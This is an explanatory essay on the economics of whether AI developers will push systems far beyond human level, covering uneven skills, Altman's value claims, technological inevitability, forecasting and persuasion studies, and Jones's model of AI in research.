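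Passing human level can also take a long time. *The Problem* claimed that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged this. One said it was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and asked whether "very soon" meant ten years. A defender of the text conceded that the wording was hyperbolic, but maintained that people wrongly assume skilled humans are near the top of the possible range. According to Grace, chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997.

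AI has improved much faster at mathematics than it did at chess. Five years before the results of late 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported as progress a model that did worse than schoolchildren. Even so, Bostrom's "few moments" is an exaggeration, and AI could plausibly stay roughly as good as people at most work for several years. That would give developers time to learn how much customers will pay for each further improvement.

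Nothing in current training methods rules out AI far beyond human level, but that only means developers can keep going if they have a reason to. MIRI notes that giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than widening the human birth canal. But someone has to pay for the chips. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, and today's airliners are slower because airlines couldn't make enough money from the extra speed.

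### Uneven skills

Developers might pass human level without aiming to. MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which describes the systems of late 2026 well. The strongest skills will already exceed human level when the weakest reach it.

The scores below are invented, and only show at which skills the system is behind people and at which it is well ahead. A score of 100 means the system is as good as a skilled person.

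| Skill | Today | If every skill rises by 60 | If only the weak skills rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 160 | 220 | 160 |
| Writing code | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Planning a long project | 70 | 130 | 100 |
| Working out what a client wants | 40 | 100 | 100 |

If all four skills improve together, the system will already be far better than people at proofs and code when it first reaches human level in every skill. To get a system that only matched people at everything, a developer would have had to stop improving its mathematics at 100 and wait for the other skills to catch up, and it is too late to do that with real systems.

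The last column shows why this might not lead to far-superhuman AI. Suppose a job needs all four skills and the results are only as good as the weakest one. Today's system scores 40 on that job, and better theorem proving wouldn't change the score. A developer that wants to sell AI for this job should therefore work on planning and understanding clients. Once both reach 100, the system can do the whole job at human level, but it is far better than people only at mathematics.

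Even the lead in mathematics may be worth less than it seems. Grace argues that AI should be compared with people who have the latest tools, because those tools raise what people can do. In this example, a skilled person can already use today's system for proofs and code and do the rest herself. Her scores are then 160, 120, 100 and 100, the same as in the last column. The new system may be much cheaper, but its work is no better than hers. Grace adds that a tool is clumsier to use than an ability in one's own head, but that this matters mainly for quick, unimportant tasks. Someone choosing a house, for example, loses little by stopping to get out a calculator.

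On the other hand, uneven skills make the next improvement cheaper. To raise the whole job from 100 to 120, the developer has to improve only planning and understanding clients, because the other two skills are already at that level. An employer might pay enough for better work to cover progress on two skills but not on all four.

Real development probably falls between the two columns. Developers have reason to fix the weak skills that hold back sales, but Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics suggests that the strong skills will keep improving too. The first human-level AI will therefore very likely be superhuman at some things, as AI Impacts' definition requires. Far-superhuman ability on most tasks would still require someone to keep paying for improvement after the weak skills had caught up.

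### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop in the near future. He bases this on three claims about the economics of AI in *Three Observations*, a 2025 blog post. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every twelve months. The third is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature."

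The claim about resources explains why he needs such a strong claim about value. If R stands for resources and I for intelligence, then

I = log₁₀ R

Each extra unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before. Value grows exponentially if each unit multiplies it by the same number, such as two. It grows super-exponentially if that number keeps rising and eventually passes any limit. With invented figures, the difference looks like this:

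| Resources | Value if it doubles at each step | Value if the multiplier rises |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $500 billion |

The third model costs $90 billion more than the second. If value only doubles, the third model adds $10 billion in value and investment should stop. In the last column, where value grows first fivefold and then twentyfold, it adds $475 billion. Exponential growth in value therefore justifies continued investment only if each step multiplies value by about ten or more. If Altman's claim is true, larger investments will eventually return more than they cost.

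The word "eventually" matters because value that grew by 10% at one step, 20% at the next and ever faster after that could also be super-exponential, but investors would lose money on the early steps. To show that investment should continue in the near future, Altman would need to know how much the next step is worth, which he can't work out from the general shape of the curve.

He gives evidence for his other two claims but none for this one. He bases the logarithm on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. As evidence of falling costs, he notes that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He later said, according to Fortune (2025), that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold each year for five years. He also described a programming task that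 once took an expert days and that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar. These examples show that work of a given quality is becoming very cheap, but not what better work would be worth.

Altman's main illustration fits the case that human-level AI is enough. He describes a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, but has no great new ideas and needs a lot of supervision. He then asks readers to imagine a million of them in every field of knowledge work. The gains come from the number of agents and their low cost, as in Hanson's and Smith's arguments.

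Human incomes give some reason to doubt that value rises so steeply. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, suggests something similar about research. It took about 100,000 people several years, and Grace observes that the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of his time, did not let them finish almost immediately.

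Neither example refutes Altman. Wages leave out what a scientist's discoveries are worth to everyone else, and all human ability may lie in a narrow part of the range open to AI. Grace also describes a situation that would fit his claim. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, the first system to solve a ten is only slightly better than they are, yet it does something humanity couldn't. Value can jump at thresholds like this. But for the jumps to add up to super-exponential growth, valuable problems would have to keep becoming solvable at an increasing rate, and Altman gives no reason to expect that.

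Even if he is right about society, investors may not benefit. Altman compares AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy, and says people don't think much about transistor companies because the gains are so widely distributed. If AI follows the same pattern, V₂ − V₁ could be huge while s is tiny. The value to society would then poorly predict how long companies will keep increasing their spending.

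### Whether anyone can choose to stop

The most sweeping argument is that people's preferences hardly matter, because someone will build any profitable technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this case in *The future of AI is already written*, on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

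They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions and tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and cities on rectangular grids. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

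Barnett and his co-authors accept that societies have held some technologies back, but claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and oil do the same job at a similar price, and could do without human cloning because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

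They place AI that fully replaces human workers in this last group. Someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room she is cleaning, so the number of workers limits how many rooms can be cleaned. A factory that makes a thousand cleaning robots removes that limit. A country that refused such machines would quickly fall behind countries that used them.

However, a robot that cleans as well as a person is enough for this example. Barnett and colleagues argue for automating all human jobs, which requires machines at human level, not far above it. Their explanation of nuclear power even suggests that going far beyond human level would be easier to prevent. Once human-level AI is cheap and plentiful, it will be a close substitute for far-superhuman AI in most ordinary work, as gas is for nuclear power. By their reasoning, societies could then restrict the stronger systems without losing much.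 The exceptions would be tasks that no number of human-level systems can do, and contests between companies or armies in which a small lead decides the winner.

Other critics argue that even profitable technologies are not inevitable. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls a confident prediction that failed: between 1997 and 2002, the magazine WIRED regularly presented human cloning as the future and told readers to get used to it. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, although wheelbarrows or handcarts could have moved the goods that slaves carried. He also accuses Mechanize of first saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, then applying this only to technologies with decisive advantages. The narrower claim can't be disproved if every technology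 that people forgo is judged not to have been decisive.

That criticism is fair when someone labels a technology decisive only after the fact. It does less damage to the claim that AI is decisive, because that claim was made in advance. Drago's best historical example is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal, and kept funding them until they could. This doesn't contradict the rule about substitutes, but it shows that people can create a good substitute where none existed. Drago wants researchers to do the same with AI that assists workers. He thinks they have the power to do it while talent is scarce, and notes that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

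The largest sums come from case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, which his colleagues discuss in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has deployed it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies could have tested vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. That might have saved many thousands of lives, but no company did it until several vaccines had been approved in the usual way. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds cases the project has not yet investigated, including human genetic engineering.

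These cases show that a large benefit to society isn't enough to get a technology built. They are weaker evidence about private incentives, because no company can charge everyone who benefits from cooler summers. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone was resisting a strong temptation. Nuclear power is a better test. Switching from coal could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, yet safety rules there have raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restrictions on the technology's use also slowed its development.

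AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power in some ways. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of their technology's value than nuclear developers do, and notes that a data centre training a powerful model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Many researchers have already built their careers on AI, whereas scientists discouraged work on geoengineering before the field grew large. But past restraint doesn't determine what people can do in future. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to act together as constant when it could improve. If it does, governments might be able to stop a technology that their predecessors could only have delayed.

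## How much room tasks leave above human performance

Governments need to restrain developers only if developers are tempted to build systems that exceed human ability. That temptation depends on whether such systems would get better results than human-level ones. On some tasks they wouldn't, just as a child who can count the eggs in a carton does it as well as any machine ever will. If most paid work is like that, the extra value of a stronger system (V₂ − V₁) is close to zero, and developers have little economic reason to build one.

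### Solved tasks and irreducible error

People have already reached the ceiling on some tasks. A careful ten-year-old can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent. Similarly, no one can improve on a restaurant booking that is already correct.

Other tasks have a ceiling because of irreducible error, the error that remains after someone has made the best possible use of the available information. It arises when an outcome is partly random, or when the data that would settle the matter don't exist. Forecasting shows how little room this can leave. The Brier score of a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who gives it a probability of q can expect a score of

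0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% expects a score of 0.25, and someone who knows the true odds expects 0.24. A decent forecaster who says 55% expects 0.2425, so even the most intelligent forecaster possible could improve on her score by only 0.0025. A trader might still pay well for that edge if her rivals lack it. More predictable events leave more room for improvement. If the true chance is 95%, knowing the odds lowers the expected score to 0.0475, while always saying 50% still gives 0.25.

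Nobody can observe the true chance of an event. Suppose half of the events that look like 60% chances really have a 90% chance, and the other half a 30% chance. Forecasters who can't tell the two kinds apart will say 60% every time, score 0.24 on average, and appear to have reached the limit. A forecaster who can tell them apart will score 0.15. A long record of scores that don't improve is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, unless people have also tried better data and methods without success.

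Better data have diminishing returns in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors keep growing. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error gives two more days of useful forecasts, and making it a thousand times smaller gives only about twenty. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random about 15 days ahead.

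### The claim that people are already near the limit

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks have high irreducible error and that people already perform close to the limit. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they doubt that AI will leave people far behind, because people have always become more capable by using tools, and AI is another tool. In their view, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use it.

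Narayanan and Kapoor regard slowness as an important human weakness. They think it explains why chess programs are so far ahead that a human partner can hardly improve on the program's moves. But they argue that most work doesn't require fast reactions or rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the rest.

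They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions apply particularly to teams of trained humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They admit that the terms of these predictions are a little loose, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience or poor calibration (giving probabilities that are regularly too high or too low).

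François Chollet made a more general claim in March 2026, in posts that Noahpinion quotes. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimality bound, a best possible value that no mind can exceed. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, more polishing changes little. He grants that clever individuals haven't quite reached the bound, and that machines will have more speed and memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

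An engine's conversion ratio also has an upper bound, because an engine can't turn more than all of its fuel's energy into motion. An engine that already uses 95% of the energy can improve by only about 5%, but one that uses 5% could improve twentyfold. Chollet's argument therefore depends on how close people are to the bound, which his comparison with a ball doesn't establish. A bound on the ratio also doesn't limit the total. A system that learns no more from each fact than a person does can still learn more overall if it takes in a million times as many facts.

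Noah Smith had suggested a narrower version a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but Smith expects he would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when talking about where to have lunch. This is plausible, because good advice about lunch depends mostly on what the diner likes and what the kitchen is cooking well that day. An adviser who doesn't know those things can't work them out by being cleverer.

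### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. They measured each persuader's effect against the effect of a chat about a non-political subject.

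The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, and 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

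| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

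AI won largely because it wrote more. It sent messages of 294 words on average in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without them. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion across both human and AI persuaders, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

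This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is a human weakness, but not their view that it rarely matters. Few people would have expected a conversation about politics to call for superhuman speed. The results also count against the idea that experts are near the limit of persuasion. AI changed opinions by about 50% more than the elite debaters did. Among participants who started out opposed to a position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

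However, the experiments didn't meet all the prediction's conditions. The humans were trained, but each of them wrote alone. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, so the debaters couldn't use prepared paragraphs. A team that could paste from a good file of facts might have come much closer to the number of claims AI made.

More importantly, people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their self-interest, because participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20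 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily, and a £1 donation is even weaker evidence. Their prediction about persuasion therefore hasn't been refuted, though partly because it is hard to test, since researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves.

The lasting effect of persuasion may also have a lower limit than the immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the effect of AI on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might make the changes last longer, but these experiments didn't test that.

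### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants compete over about four months to forecast things such as the price of oil or the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

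The cup is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, AI doesn't compete against a trained team, and many of the questions aren't about geopolitics. It also gives the most points to entrants who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which may favour software that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

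Metaculus, which runs the cup, also holds a contest much closer to the terms of the prediction. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26 for that summer. The professionals clearly won in 2025, but both 2026 gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

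The professionals are trained, compete as a team, and may well have had tools, since many human forecasters now use AI for research. AI has caught up with them but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them, so the prediction about forecasting still stands. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, treats both predictions as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

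"Soon" could still be right, though. If people are near the limit, AI should reach their level and stay there. If they aren't, it should keep improving and pass them. Both views predict a period of near equality, and the change between the two seasons of 2026 was too small to show which is correct.

The detailed results give some reason to think that the limit is higher. Two teams with the same information that had both reached the limit would give identical probabilities and get identical scores. But the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring, and the AI team made up most of the difference by winning some of the others by larger margins. At least one team therefore had room to improve, though perhaps not much, on each of those questions, unless it lacked information that the other had.

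Comparisons with other human forecasters are harder to interpret. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best models had probably caught up with them on the institute's own test. A reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer AI models are still being compared with a fixed human result.

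Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each event is. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 AI and human entrants had clearly beaten the prices, after allowing for the luck that comes with so many attempts. We would expect this result if market prices were close to the limit of how well these events can be predicted.

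Gamblers have had more success against the markets. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. He couldn't have done that if the prices had always been right, but his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and a result picked from the very top may owe something to luck. FutureSearch, a company whose AI bets where it disagrees with the market, gained a more ordinary 6% between June and September.

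The error in forecasts about AI itself may be reducible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Random errors should include overestimates too, so repeated underestimates suggest that forecasters are missing something they could learn. But many forecasts about AI go wrong together when the whole field speeds up, so some experts count these failures as one large mistake.

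People have also underestimated how far ahead events can be predicted. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Anyone who had seen only the regular forecasters' results might have thought that events more than two months away were unpredictable. Today's AI systems have faults that developers can probably fix. Telling the Future notes that they sometimes can't read web pages that people can read, and cites this as evidence that they are not near their ceiling. Questions about events years away may leave the most room to outperform people, but it also takes years to check the answers.

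### Go, proofs and software

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so it has no irreducible error. A best possible way to play exists, but the game has far too many positions for anyone to calculate it. AlphaGo showed that the best professionals were far from perfect. Before then, people could have believed they were close, since nobody had ever beaten them by much.

Mathematics as a whole has no ceiling. Proving a theorem completes that task, but there are always harder questions that nobody has answered. Even after GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath, plenty of unsolved mathematics remained.

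Software falls in between. Most large programs could run faster, fail less often and resist more attacks, and nobody knows what the best possible version would look like. Even small improvements in reliability can matter a great deal. If a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an engineer who gets 99% of steps right will succeed 37% of the time, while a system that gets 99.9% right will succeed 90% of the time. Real projects can survive some mistakes, because testing catches many of them, but the system's advantage grows with the length of the project.

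Greater ability has limited value in some software work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has hired outside programmers knows how much of the effort goes into specifying exactly what the customer wants. A more able programmer may ask better questions, but can't build the right program for a customer who hasn't yet decided what it should do.

### Speed and cost below a ceiling

AI may be able to do a task much faster and more cheaply than people even if the task leaves no room for better results. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. These savings require only AI that forecasts as well as people do, so they give developers a reason to make human-level systems cheaper, but not more intelligent.

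With enough cheap forecasts, people might also be able to answer questions that one good forecast can't. Suppose a government wants to know whether a tax cut would cause growth, and ten other factors, such as war or high oil prices, could each be present or absent. A thorough answer would cover all 1,024 combinations. At $10,000 each, human forecasts would cost over $10 million, while AI forecasts at $5 each would cost about $5,000. An Astral Codex Ten article reports that at least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method requires AI to forecast what would happen under given conditions, and the experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still worse at this than the best superforecasters.

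## What extra intelligence is worth when other inputs are scarce

Doing one task much better may change little if something else holds up the project. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but it would still take years of clinical trials to find out whether the drug works. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should get used to asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

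### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that even this would transform the world within days, because at least five things limit what intelligence can do.

Work in the physical world takes time, since cells need days to grow and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody will ever predict them much better than people do now, because of the same irreducible error that limits forecasts. Laws, habits and fears also slow progress, and Amodei thinks they have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight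 and even lifts. The laws of physics limit what anyone can build, such as how many transistors fit on a chip before they become unreliable.

Of these limits, only the laws of physics are absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around much of the rest. A very able system might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. The marginal return to intelligence could therefore be low in the first year and much higher over a decade.

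Even so, Amodei expects returns to diminish. He predicts that AI will keep getting smarter quickly but that other factors will eventually limit its effect. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes this prediction and questions how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turned Amodei's question into a calculation in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He treats research as a large number of tasks that depend on each other, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

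In the model, the effect of better AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on how much machines produce per dollar at those tasks, and on the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones measures the last of these with a parameter called theta (θ). If r₁ to rₙ are the outputs of n equally important tasks, then the rate of progress is proportional to

[(r₁^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

This is a type of average, and theta determines how much the weakest tasks lower it. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and one improves a millionfold. If theta is 1, the result is the ordinary average, about 500,000. As theta approaches 0, the result approaches 1,000. If theta is −1, the result is just under 2, and no further improvement in that task can raise it above 2. If theta is extremely negative, the result stays close to 1, as in the pizza kitchen, where extra cooks are useless without another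 oven. Jones considers only negative values of theta.

When theta is −1, research behaves like a job whose steps happen one after another, so their delays add up. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labour, so Jones supposes that machines account for the other third. In this case they also account for a third of the delay. If machines became infinitely good, their steps would take no time and the project would take two-thirds as long. The team could also move its machine budget to the human steps, which would raise spending on them by 50% and cut the remaining time by a third. The project would then take four-ninths of the original time, so progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

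However, AI can't replace all the machines, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, progress is just 1.44 times as fast, even if AI becomes infinitely good at them.

Jones's formula also gives the effect of smaller improvements. If machines become λ times as productive at all their tasks, the speed-up is

1 / (2/3 + 1/(3√λ))²

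The square root appears because the team takes the gain partly as faster machine work and partly as savings to spend on people.

| Improvement in AI or machines | Speed-up if all machine tasks improve | Speed-up if half of them improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| 100 times | 2.04 | 1.38 |
| No limit | 2.25 | 1.44 |

The first tenfold improvement in all machine tasks speeds up research by 68%. The second adds another 22%, and all further improvements together add only about 10%.

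These results depend heavily on theta. If it were −0.5, infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.25, and with the strictest possible bottlenecks, by only 1.5. Jones chose −1 partly because of his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated that theta was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But they compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines, so the estimate may not apply to AI.

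Jones also argues from experience. Economists often have to invert a large matrix, which would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. Telescopes and microscopes likewise improved enormously on human eyesight without speeding up whole sciences to the same degree. These examples are good evidence that being superhuman at a few research tasks isn't enough, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most of them.

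Even a gain capped at the smallest of these limits would matter a great deal over a long period. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has transformed life since 1870. Growth 1.44 times as fast would be about 2.6% a year, and Jones estimates that living standards would then be 50 times as high in 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But he expects a burst of AI progress to raise growth more at first than later, because new ideas tend to become harder to find.

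### Breadth and height

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Suppose machines start with half of all research tasks, and that people go on doing a fraction h of the tasks they have today. With the same theta and the same spending, the speed-up is

1 / (2h/3 + (2 − h)/(3√λ))²

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | No limit |
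|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Until few human tasks remain, automating more of them speeds up progress more than improving the machines does. In a field where machines are ten times better than now and AI has taken over a quarter of the human tasks, another tenfold improvement raises the speed-up in progress from 2.5 to 3.4, while taking over another quarter of the tasks raises it to 4.1. Once AI has taken over 90%, improving the machines helps more. Another tenfold improvement then raises the speed-up from 14 to 59, while automating the last human tasks raises it only to 22.5. When no human tasks are left, returns stop diminishing, and each tenfold improvement makes progress ten times as fast.

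Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses. If theta is −1 and more than about half of today's human research tasks can't be done on a computer, the geniuses won't speed up progress tenfold, no matter how intelligent they are. If AI can take over 80% of the research tasks, machines about ten times better would be enough.

In this model, "better" AI means AI that produces more per dollar. Ten copies of a system that each cost a tenth as much count the same as one system that produces ten times as much, so many of the gains in the table could come from human-level AI that keeps getting cheaper. The starting figures also imply that machines already produce four times as much per dollar as people would at the same tasks, and the table assumes they'll have the same lead on any tasks they take over. AI that did a researcher's work equally well at exactly the same cost wouldn't speed anything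 up.

We can't use the model to estimate how much superhuman quality is worth where adding more researchers doesn't help. If no number of ordinary researchers could find a certain idea, making them ten times cheaper would be useless, but it would still be a tenfold improvement in the formula. This may not matter much for Jones's question of how fast research could go, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether anyone needs AI more intelligent than people.

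### Is a more able system also a broader one?

Jones varies breadth and height separately, but a single improvement could increase both. In his model, a machine takes over a task once it produces more per dollar than a person does. A system that gets better at everything will reach that point on more tasks. A developer who wants breadth may therefore also increase height.

On each new task, though, the system only needs to match people at a lower cost. The first large reward comes from bringing its weakest skills up to human level, as in the earlier example of a job that is only as good as its weakest part. The reward for going beyond human level comes later and may be even larger, because each additional improvement is worth most when AI does nearly everything.

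Some tasks stay with people however able AI becomes. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives the example of radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year a model had beaten them on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels. Real scans vary more than test scans, and hospitals need someone to take legal responsibility. Garicano adds that much of the work is managing patients, not classifying images. A more accurate model might handle the variety of real scans better, but it still couldn't take legal responsibility.

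The number of such tasks differs greatly between fields. Jones thinks very intelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, he thinks it might speed up progress only modestly.

Even in mathematics, AI can create new work for people. If mathematicians have to read every AI proof before they can use it, and the proofs are as hard to follow as mathematicians now complain they are, reading becomes the bottleneck. Software can partly solve this by confirming that a formal proof is correct, but it can't show a mathematician why the theorem is true. Jones expects that how widely researchers can use AI will depend partly on its ability to check its own work.

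Fast progress in a few fields may also have a limited effect on society, because people need many different things. Someone saved from cancer by a new drug can still die of heart disease. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. If the economy had two equally important halves with a theta of −1 between them, infinite progress in one half would only double total output.

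### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI researcher and an economist, focus on a second bottleneck in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector even though they take a lot of thought. Physical inputs change the world, and intelligence makes the changes less wasteful. Better control software can help a car factory waste less steel and keep its machines busy, but eventually the machines are running as fast as they safely can.

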